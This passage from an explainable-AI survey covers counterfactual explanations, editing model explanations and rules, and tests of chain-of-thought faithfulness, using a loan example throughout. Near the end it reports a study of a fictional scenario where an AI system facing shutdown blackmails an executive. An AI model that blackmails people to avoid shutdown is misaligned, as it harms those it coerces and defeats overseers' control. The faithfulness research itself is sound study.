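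That guarantee is weaker when the search runs on a surrogate. ReasonX works on decision trees. If the bank's model is a tree, the answers describe the model itself. If it is a neural network, the developer first has to fit a tree that imitates it. State and colleagues estimate how well the tree agrees with the original model by sampling 10,000 points from the range the answer covers, running the original model on each, and reporting the share that get the promised outcome. If the answer is a single point, the tool runs the original model once.

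A high share can still mislead someone at the edge of the range. Suppose the surrogate's answer for people with a clean history is "earn 60 or more", and the tool samples incomes from 60 to 100 and loans from 0 to 100. The bank's formula would approve 90% of these applications, but an applicant who earned 60 and asked for 100 would score 0.60 and be refused. The tool also samples evenly across the range, so the share among real applicants could be higher or lower. The bank should run its actual model on an applicant's exact figures before she changes jobs because of such an answer.

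Even that result applies only to the current model. State and colleagues note that a counterfactual can stop working when the model is retrained. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.85 while the applicant is looking for a better-paid job, an income of 60 will no longer be enough.

### Rerunning a language model and asking it

The loan formula always gives the same score for the same application. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. Suppose a model approves the applicant in 40% of runs when her income is 45 and in 60% when it is 60. Someone who runs each version once has a 36% chance of seeing a refusal turn into an approval, a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, and a 48% chance of seeing no change. The system needs to run each version many times to estimate the effect. It should also start a new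 conversation for every run, because the model's earlier answer can influence the next one.

A language model can also be asked to predict what it would have said, without being run on the changed input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate these predictions are in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave seven language models three simple yes-or-no tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. In the income task, the models predicted from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each dataset contained every possible combination of values for two to four features, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected each model's answer for every case, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

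They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would have given the opposite answer, and looked up its actual prediction for the revised case. In one condition the model could make any revision, and in the other they asked for the smallest possible one and defined how to measure its size. The results for OpenAI's o3 show the pattern. The overshoot is how far the successful revisions went beyond the change needed, as a share of the largest possible distance in the dataset.

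| o3's revisions | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped the prediction | 100% | About 40% |
| Average overshoot (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Exactly the smallest change (income, houses, heart disease) | 4.3%, 0%, 0% | 26.2%, 23.9%, 17.5% |

When o3 could make any change, it often made a very large one. Asked to turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When it had to make the smallest change that would work, it usually changed too little. The other models had similar trouble. On the income task, the average share of revisions that flipped the prediction fell from 97.1% to 36.3% when the prompt required the smallest change.

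In the loan case, the first failure would be like telling the applicant that she would have been approved if she earned 500 and borrowed 1, which is true but nearly useless. The second would be like telling her to earn 50, which is much more dangerous because it sounds like precise advice, but she would still be refused if she followed it.

Mayne and colleagues found that random variation could not account for most of the failures. They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and 91.4% of its unsuccessful revisions failed under every wording. The model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where the answer changed. The smallest counterfactuals lie in or near that band, so they most need to be rerun several times.

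o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so the problem was not simply arithmetic either. The researchers also read 30 reasoning texts by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The texts often referred to an external system whose decisions the model could not check. Instructing the model to predict its own answer step by step only raised its success rate on the house task from 21.4% to 23.3%.

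The tasks were simplified and the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But among the seven, generally more capable models did not do consistently better. The results are compatible with the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that self-explanations help others predict a model's behaviour, because a self-explanation can correctly indicate that income matters without identifying the income at which the decision changes. A system can still use a language model to suggest counterfactuals, as long as it runs the model on each suggestion before showing it to the user.

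### Whether counterfactuals help people understand a model

A single counterfactual gives the user one set of inputs that would change the outcome, and she has to guess whether nearby values would too. An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead. For example, the applicant could learn that the bank would approve her for any income between 60 and 70 combined with any loan between 50 and 60.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two formats in an online experiment with 236 people. An AI model predicted the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. Each participant saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed which changes to a house would lower its predicted price by 50,000.

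In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, if they had one, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true price than those of the group with no explanation. The differences for the single-point group (p = 0.079) and the SHAP group (p = 0.163) were not significant. The three explanation types also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that intervals were clearly superior. Participants could also do well in these rounds by staying close to the AI's prediction, whether or not they understood it.

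The next 20 rounds were a better test of understanding. Participants saw a new house without the AI's prediction or an explanation and had to estimate the prediction, which is a measure of simulatability. No group did significantly better than the others, so any benefit the interval group had gained from the explanations did not measurably help them predict the model's output.

In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between letting the AI estimate the price and estimating it themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations when participants could see all ten features, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of them. Relying on the AI was often sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would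 have relied just as much on a less accurate model.

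## Editing an explanation's features, concepts and rules

Some systems let the loan applicant strike out a reason she rejects, such as the size of her loan. The edit may change only what the system displays, or it may change a value the model uses on the way to its decision or the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers the model learns in training, such as the weight of 0.005 on her loan.

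Users also mean different things by an edit. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an expert who rejects an explanation may agree with the answer but think the model reached it for the wrong reason, while a novice who accepts one may mean only that it was helpful. If a system records both responses as a thumbs up or down, its developers cannot tell whether to change the model or the wording of the explanation.

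### Edits to the display

A selective explanation emphasises the reasons that a particular user would consider relevant and plays down the rest, much as people do when they explain things to each other. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built one for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. LIME picks the ten words that contributed most to a prediction. A second, much simpler model uses feedback about ten other reviews to predict which of these words the user would consider relevant. The display greys out the rest, and the review model stays the same.

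In the first of two experiments, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the model's help. One group had first written down the words they would base their judgments on, another had agreed or disagreed with the words LIME highlighted, and a control group saw the ordinary highlights. Giving feedback made people rate the AI as more useful but did not significantly change their accuracy. Those who wrote down their own words listed only 11 on average, mostly positive ones, and the system then often greyed out "best" and "like", which the model had used and a careful reader would use too.

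The second experiment had 161 participants and based the greying on the majority view of people in the first. When the researchers drew the reviews at random, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. They made no significant difference on the original 20 reviews. The model was wrong on half the reviews in these experiments, compared with about 15% normally. If people responded in the same way at its normal error rate, accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points instead of 7.

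The greying probably helped because it removed evidence for wrong answers. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. But if the model calls a good review negative partly because of the words "this" and "to", greying them obscures part of the real reason for its decision. The greying shifted the emphasis from what the model did to what it should have done. Participants felt they understood the model better, but nobody tested whether they could predict its output.

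Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension and greyed words out instead of hiding them so that the information would remain. In the loan case, the applicant can still see from a grey bar of −0.30 that her loan counted. If the system hid the bar, she would see only +0.50 and +0.45, but she could notice that they add up to more than the 0.8 she needed. A list of highlighted words has no total to check, so readers cannot tell that one is missing.

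### Edits to a value the model uses

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. The first turns the input, usually an image, into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second predicts the answer from those scores alone. A user who thinks a score is wrong can change it with a slider, and the second stage runs again with the new value.

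The bank could use a similar design, with a neural network that reads incomes from scanned payslips and passes them to the formula. Suppose the applicant earns 60 but the network reads 45. When she corrects the figure, her score rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and she gets the loan. The new explanation is true of the new decision, because the formula used 60. But the first refusal was still based on 45, and the network will misread the next payslip of the same kind because her edit didn't change its parameters. She would also have scored 0.80 if she had earned 45 and moved the slider until the bank approved her.

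*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with such sliders. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a different growth, using a model that scored concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The model classified 70% of the images correctly. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model that picked the best move 98.9% of the time, and others had one that did so 81.3% of the time.

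Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them. Only 14 of the experts' 93 adjustments and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's prediction.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Players agreed with it on 86.7% of the turns when they used a slider and 77.1% of the others. However, the first figure includes agreement with any prediction the model made before, during or after the adjustments, so players who used the sliders had more predictions to agree with. On slider turns, they agreed with the model's first prediction 76.7% of the time and its last 83.3%, a difference of four turns out of only about 60. Some players may also have moved the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to do, which Furby and colleagues would count as trust.

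Using the sliders did not significantly improve players' choices. Players did choose better when they saw the concepts without sliders than when they saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042). The share of best moves rose from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one.

The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the images for which they used a slider and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped experts match their trust to the model's accuracy. But experts may have tended to use the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, and a study of 12 people is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

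People's corrections often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except with the weaker blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weigh concepts differently from people. If so, a display that lists "plaque" beside a diagnosis of melanoma can be faithful about the first stage and still mislead a dermatologist who assumes that the plaque led to the diagnosis. She could check this by moving the slider.

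### Edits that retrain the model

An edit has to change a model's parameters to stop the model from using a reason in future. Explanatory interactive learning does this by training the model on users' objections. In the procedure from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the model makes a prediction and explains it, and the user checks both and corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the reasons the model should not have used, such as irrelevant words in a document.

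The aim of editing is usually to remove shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answers in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. Researchers call relying on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

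Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added users' objections to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct outcome for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives that outcome. The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the user marked input j as irrelevant to case n, and the derivative measures how much a tiny change in that input, xₙⱼ, would shift the model's log-probabilities. Squaring it penalises shifts in either direction. The third term keeps the parameters θᵢ from growing too large. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms, and Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

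If the applicant strikes out her loan, A becomes 1 for the loan in her case. Training then pushes the effect of a small change in her loan towards zero.

Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They put a grey patch in a corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on images without patches. Because the test shades were random, this is good evidence that the network no longer depended on the patches. An explanation that left out the patches would have been much weaker evidence, because the penalty acts directly on the explanation.

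One user's objection may have little effect by itself. In a simpler test with coloured images, the network switched to a different rule only after the researchers marked about 1,000 images, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

A model can also satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut, because the penalty covers only tiny changes around the marked cases. Suppose the bank's formula subtracted nothing for loans up to 50 and 0.30 for anything larger. At a loan of 60, borrowing slightly more or less does not change the score, so the penalty is zero. But the applicant scores 0.65, and she would score 0.95 with a loan of 50. An explanation based on tiny changes would show that the size of her loan did not matter.

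*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a classifier that has two inputs, one of which should not affect its answers. After training with the penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on that input locally but curved overall, so the input still affected some answers. Smoothing the parameters more strongly fixed this. Training the model to give the same answer over a range of values for the irrelevant input also worked, but that becomes difficult with many irrelevant inputs.

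The formula has another gap when there are only two outcomes, because it adds their log-probabilities before taking the derivative. If the model gives the applicant exactly a 50% chance of approval, a tiny change that raises one log-probability lowers the other by the same amount. The penalty is then zero however strongly her loan affects the decision, even though a small change could matter most for borderline applicants like her.

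Users cannot express some objections by marking inputs. If a model sorts objects by colour when it should use shape, the same pixels show both, so marking them would also penalise the use of shape. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) therefore lets users correct explanations at the level of concepts. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) reports that explanatory interactive learning can remove Clever Hans behaviour, but that with some data a network cannot completely stop relying on the wrong reasons without becoming less accurate. A bank in that position might weaken the penalty, and the loan would then still affect the decision after the applicant had struck it out.

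### Rewriting the rules

When users mark an input as irrelevant, they don't specify what the model should do instead. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, which lets them specify this. It fits a decision tree to a neural network's predictions and first shows users this surrogate. They can then change the tree's thresholds, add or delete tests, or write their own rules.

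CoExplain then turns her tree back into a network. Each test, such as "income is at least 45", becomes two units, one for true and one for false. Where a branch requires two tests, the next layer computes max(0, p + q − 1) from their outputs p and q, which gives 1 if both are 1 and 0 if either is 0. The last layer adds up the values of the branches that lead to the same outcome and caps the total at 1.

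This conversion is exact, as Chen and colleagues say, as long as every unit in the first layer outputs 0 or 1. But to make the network trainable, they use a smooth curve that gives values in between. Suppose the user's tree approves anyone who passes an income test and then a loan test, and an applicant barely passes both, scoring 0.6 for true and 0.4 for false on each. The branch for approval outputs 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, while the branch for failing the income test outputs 0.4, so the network refuses her although the tree approves her.

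The user can also ask CoExplain to improve her rules. It retrains the network, adjusting either the thresholds alone or the structure as well, with the loss

L = L(data) + λ₁ L(behaviour) + λ₂ L(topology)

The data term measures the network's errors on the training data. The behaviour term measures how much the newly fitted tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. The topology term is meant to keep the two trees similar in structure, using an estimate of how many insertions, deletions and changes separate them. The user controls both weights with sliders. CoExplain shows the new tree beside hers, and she can accept all or part of it. Participants in the user study accepted about 90% of the suggested edits. One gave up on using a house's age to predict its price because the system kept rejecting it.

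That study tested three versions of the system on 43 people from a university. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. The researchers trained the original network on one part of each dataset and gave participants guideline rules drawn from another, so that the rules would conflict with the network. For 20 cases in each of three tasks, participants predicted the model's output first without the tree and then with it.

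| | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the model's output with the tree (income) | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Same (house prices) | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Same (heart disease) | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original network's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Both editing groups predicted the model significantly better than the read-only group, but they were predicting a different model. The read-only group had to predict a network that disagreed with the rules they had just learned, while the editing groups had to predict one that followed rules they had written or accepted. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The study therefore shows that people can predict a model better once it follows their own rules, but not that editing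 helps them understand a model they cannot change.

The edited models were also less accurate on the kind of data used for the original network, though CoExplain recovered about half of the accuracy lost when people edited by hand. Editing probably lowers accuracy outside this experiment too. In an earlier study of 14 people, Chen and colleagues found that most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones.

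After the edits, the tree agreed with the network on 97.5% of predictions for income, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. Chen and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but it measures only the tree's fidelity as a surrogate for the network. They found no clear sign that lower agreement led to worse edits, but agreement varied little in their study. They also limited the trees to 16 leaves and the networks to about 150 neurons. A tree small enough for a person to edit would probably match a much larger network less closely.

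## Editing a language model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is ordinary text, so a user can edit it without tools for handling rules or parameters. The model writes its steps, the user deletes, corrects or adds one, and the model then writes what follows, including the answer. The edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so it affects only the current answer. It may not affect that answer either, because the model can reach an answer without relying on the written steps.

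### Two systems for editing steps

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which displays the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download it and alter the text it continues from. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorts the chain into topics and subtopics and flags points that depend on the user's circumstances, such as an assumption about her budget. Hippo stops to ask the user about these points. She can also edit, delete, add or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo then puts the edited text back between the markers that enclose R1's reasoning, and R1 continues from it to write its answer.

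When the user hovers over a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the related parts of the tree. GPT-4o chooses these links by comparing meanings, so a highlighted step may have had no influence on the sentence, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge.

Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, does the same in chat using only a prompt. The prompt instructs the model to number its steps, let the user change them, recalculate the steps that depend on a change, and wait for the user's approval before answering. In Yoo's example, a user asks how to make language models treat minority dialects fairly and then objects to step 4, which analyses the sources of unequal performance. The model then rewrites steps 5 to 9. The model itself selects which steps depend on the edit, and Yoo reports no user study and no test of whether it selects them correctly.

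The design also records each user's revisions and steers later reasoning towards that user's habits, such as a preference for counterexamples. This steering could make the reasoning more plausible to the user without making it more faithful.

### What people gained from editing

Pang and colleagues had 16 people use both Hippo and a version that showed the reasoning as plain text. Participants could edit the reasoning in both. They asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food, and rated each system from 1 to 7.

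| Average rating | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
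| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The result for control is fairly convincing, because sixteen people are enough to detect a large difference when everyone tries both systems. The result for confidence is not convincing, because among nine comparisons one p-value could easily fall just below 0.05 by chance. The study is too small to rule out differences in the last four rows, and it cannot show that Hippo leads to better decisions, since the dilemmas had no correct answer and the participants rated their own experience.

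It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from editing. Participants rarely changed anything unless Hippo showed them a question. With plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions, and one said of editing, "I don't know where to start." Hippo combined the tree with the questions, so either could account for the higher ratings.

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so researchers can check whether people catch mistakes. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to solve problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, in separate steps. Each step restates the information it needs, and users can click on it to see which earlier steps it relies on. If they find a mistake, they write feedback on that step, and the model rewrites that step and the ones after it. The format hardly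 changed the model's accuracy (95.9%, against 95.3% with an ordinary chain of thought), but it made the solutions about three times as long.

Schröppel recruited 122 people online and analysed the results of 80, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text, which could mean they were using outside tools. Thirty-seven of the 80 saw the separate steps and the other 43 saw ordinary solutions. Each participant judged four solutions, two of them wrong, and gave feedback on any they thought were wrong.

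| | Separate steps | Ordinary solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were significant. Calling every solution correct would have given 50% accuracy, so neither group did very well. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one mistake: 13 of the 37 shown separate steps and 24 of the 43 shown ordinary solutions. The other differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that separate steps helped people find errors, even though people rated that format more useful. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out any benefit.

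A corrected solution does not prove that the feedback worked, either. The model may have succeeded because it had a second try, and the experiment did not include a group in which the model tried again without feedback.

### Altering the reasoning to see whether it matters

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. They may cut it off partway and ask for an answer, plant an error in a step, or replace the text completely. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which follows earlier tests by Lanham and colleagues, replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis or plants a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same however much the text changes, the model probably didn't need the text. Other tests of faithfulness plant hints in the question or ask observers to predict the model's answers, without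 editing the reasoning.

Changing a single step is a much weaker test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that such changes rarely made a meaningful difference, even when the step was important, because chains of thought are repetitive and the model could recover the answer from other steps.

The largest of these experiments is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

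- adding a correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- inserting random characters into the latest step
- replacing that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- replacing the latest step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain, which produced 2.9 million chains in total. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Most models recovered on nearly all problems, whatever the type of change. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

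In another test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into the model's reasoning, starting 30% of the way through, and let the model write a paragraph between insertions. The table shows the share of all continuations that reached the correct answer. The R1 models listed are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
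|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Random variation between runs may explain some of the failures, especially for the smallest model.

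The researchers also let one model continue another's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The 1.5B model recovered on 67.1% with QwQ's reasoning and 65.3% with its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had written it.

Models often expressed doubt after a change, for example by writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Paraphrasing instead removed many of these expressions while nearly always preserving the meaning, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less than in their original reasoning, and paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. A user who only tidies the wording could therefore make the answer worse.

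Models may not notice when someone else has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open-weight models in half the cases and asked the models whether it had been changed. The models were usually only slightly better than chance, sometimes even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they were probably reacting to odd content. If a user's edit reads sensibly, a model may well continue as if it had written the step itself.

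### Recovering from an error or ignoring a correction

Suppose the bank has a language model work out the applicant's score. The prompt contains the formula and her application, which gives her income as 45, and the model writes:

1. Credit history adds 0.50.
2. Income adds 0.01 × 45 = 0.45.
3. The loan subtracts 0.005 × 60 = 0.30.
4. The score is 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.65.

A researcher changes the 0.45 in step 2 to 0.60, deletes steps 3 and 4, and lets the model continue. The model recovers from this planted error by correcting 0.01 × 45 back to 0.45, and it again arrives at 0.65.

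Now suppose the applicant really earns 60 and the bank mistyped her income. She makes the same change, from 0.45 to 0.60. The model again restores 0.45 and arrives at 0.65, so the bank refuses her, although her correct score is 0.80. The model's input and output are the same in both cases, but this time it has rejected a sincere correction. Her application still gives 45, which is a good reason to reject her figure, so she would do better to correct the application than the reasoning.

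Von Recum and colleagues started from correct reasoning, so they did not test whether a model would accept a correction to its own wrong step. High recovery rates therefore do not show that a model will accept corrections.

If the model rejects an edit without saying so, leaving the 0.60 in place and still answering 0.65, a reader who checks the sum will find that the reasoning doesn't support the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, looked for such gaps by inserting flawed reasoning into 12 open-weight models' responses to 7,186 problems. To count as faithful, a model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent or identify the flaw when it changed course. The inserted text also had to change either the conclusion of the model's new reasoning or its answer. The models failed this test in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their reasoning and answers were inconsistent. However, a model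 also fails the second requirement if it openly rejects the flawed reasoning and returns to its original conclusion, even though a user would want it to do so.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the final answers of 12 language models followed edits to their intermediate steps. They used tasks in which a fixed rule turns these steps into an answer, such as a marking scheme whose items add up to a grade. They corrected steps that a model had got wrong and put errors into steps it had got right. Models generally followed the planted errors more often than the corrections. Part of this gap may reflect difficulty, because the corrections came from problems on which the model had already made a mistake.

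Such results can be hard to interpret, as those for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, show. When it predicted the output of a short program, its answer matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but matched an edited record only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the record. If the edit introduced an error, the model could give the correct output and still be counted as unfaithful.

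Stronger instructions helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when the models passed the edited steps to an external tool that computed the answer. In the loan case, code could add up the contributions, so changing 0.45 to 0.60 would always give a total of 0.80, even if the new figure was wrong.

### Using a step or following an instruction

Even if the answer changes, the user can't be sure that the model relied on the original step. Suppose the bank uses a language model instead of the formula, and the model refuses the applicant, giving the size of her loan as the reason. She replaces that step with "Her brother has guaranteed the loan, so its size is not a concern", and the model approves her. The size of the loan may have caused the refusal. But the model may have refused her for some other reason, and her sentence may have worked as an instruction to approve, especially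 since language models tend to yield to a user's claim. In that case, she would have a false explanation of the first decision.

Hippo's study leaves the same question open. One participant added that their friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the final answer included advice on how to handle this. The remark evidently influenced the answer, but it probably would have done so in the original question too.

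A controlled test could distinguish these possibilities. The researcher keeps the reasoning before the disputed step and has the model continue many times under four conditions. The approval rates below are invented to show the two patterns.

| Condition | The model used the step | The sentence worked as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original step | 10% | 10% |
| Replace it with her sentence | 70% | 70% |
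| Delete it and add nothing | 65% | 12% |
| Keep it and add her sentence to the question | 20% | 68% |

Replacing the step gives 70% in both columns, so the edit alone cannot distinguish the two patterns. Deleting the step shows whether it was making approval less likely, and adding the sentence to the question shows whether the sentence has as large an effect outside the reasoning. The first condition is needed because the model might approve her on a rerun without any edit. Real results could fall between the two patterns if the model used the step and also responded to the sentence as an instruction.

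Deletion is difficult because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. They studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Sentences about the system's survival disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference to what the model did, although a reader would probably have taken the wish to survive as the explanation for the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on the model's behavior.

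The effect of an edit also depends on its wording. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns, into a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand had much less effect than sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in its reasoning. A user's edit may therefore fail because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, even if the model would have acted on the same idea in its own words.

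Outsiders can't run the full comparison on many commercial systems because, as Napa and colleagues note, providers of leading proprietary models do not let users insert text into the reasoning. When Han and colleagues tried to supply altered reasoning through chat messages instead, the models often treated it as user input, which makes replacing a step much the same as adding a sentence to the question. Co-CoT works entirely through chat, so every edit reaches the model as a request from the user.

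## Arguing with a system towards an agreed outcome

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a debate as a network of arguments, uses a fixed rule to determine how much a user's objection counts. The objection is added to the network with a numerical weight, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate its effect on the conclusion. When a user objects to a language model's reasoning in ordinary chat, nobody can predict how much the objection will count.

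### How a framework scores arguments

The network is usually a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Each argument has a base score, typically between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments are considered. Arguments can attack or support one another, which is why the framework is called bipolar. A rule computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. The calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, since their final strength is their base score, and works towards the claim in dispute.

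A popular rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, the rule first combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number:

F(x₁, …, xₖ) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₖ)

F is 0 if there are no attackers. The rule combines the supporters in the same way. If v⁻ is the result for the attackers, v⁺ the result for the supporters and τ the base score, the final strength σ is

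σ = τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺

σ = τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻

The score moves towards 0 when the attackers' combined strength is greater and towards 1 when the supporters' is. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) combines two strengths as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is the same formula multiplied out.

Suppose the bank decides with such a framework instead of its usual formula. The claim is "We should refuse this loan", with a base score of 0.5, and the bank refuses if the final strength is 0.5 or more. One argument supports the claim: the loan is large for the applicant's income (0.6). Another attacks it: her credit history is clean (0.3). The support leads by 0.3, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the bank refuses her. (This figure measures the case for refusing her, and only by coincidence equals her score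 under the formula.)

She now adds a second attack, that her brother has guaranteed the loan, and the system gives it a base score of 0.5. The two attacks combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 0.05 more than the support. The claim's score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the bank approves the loan.

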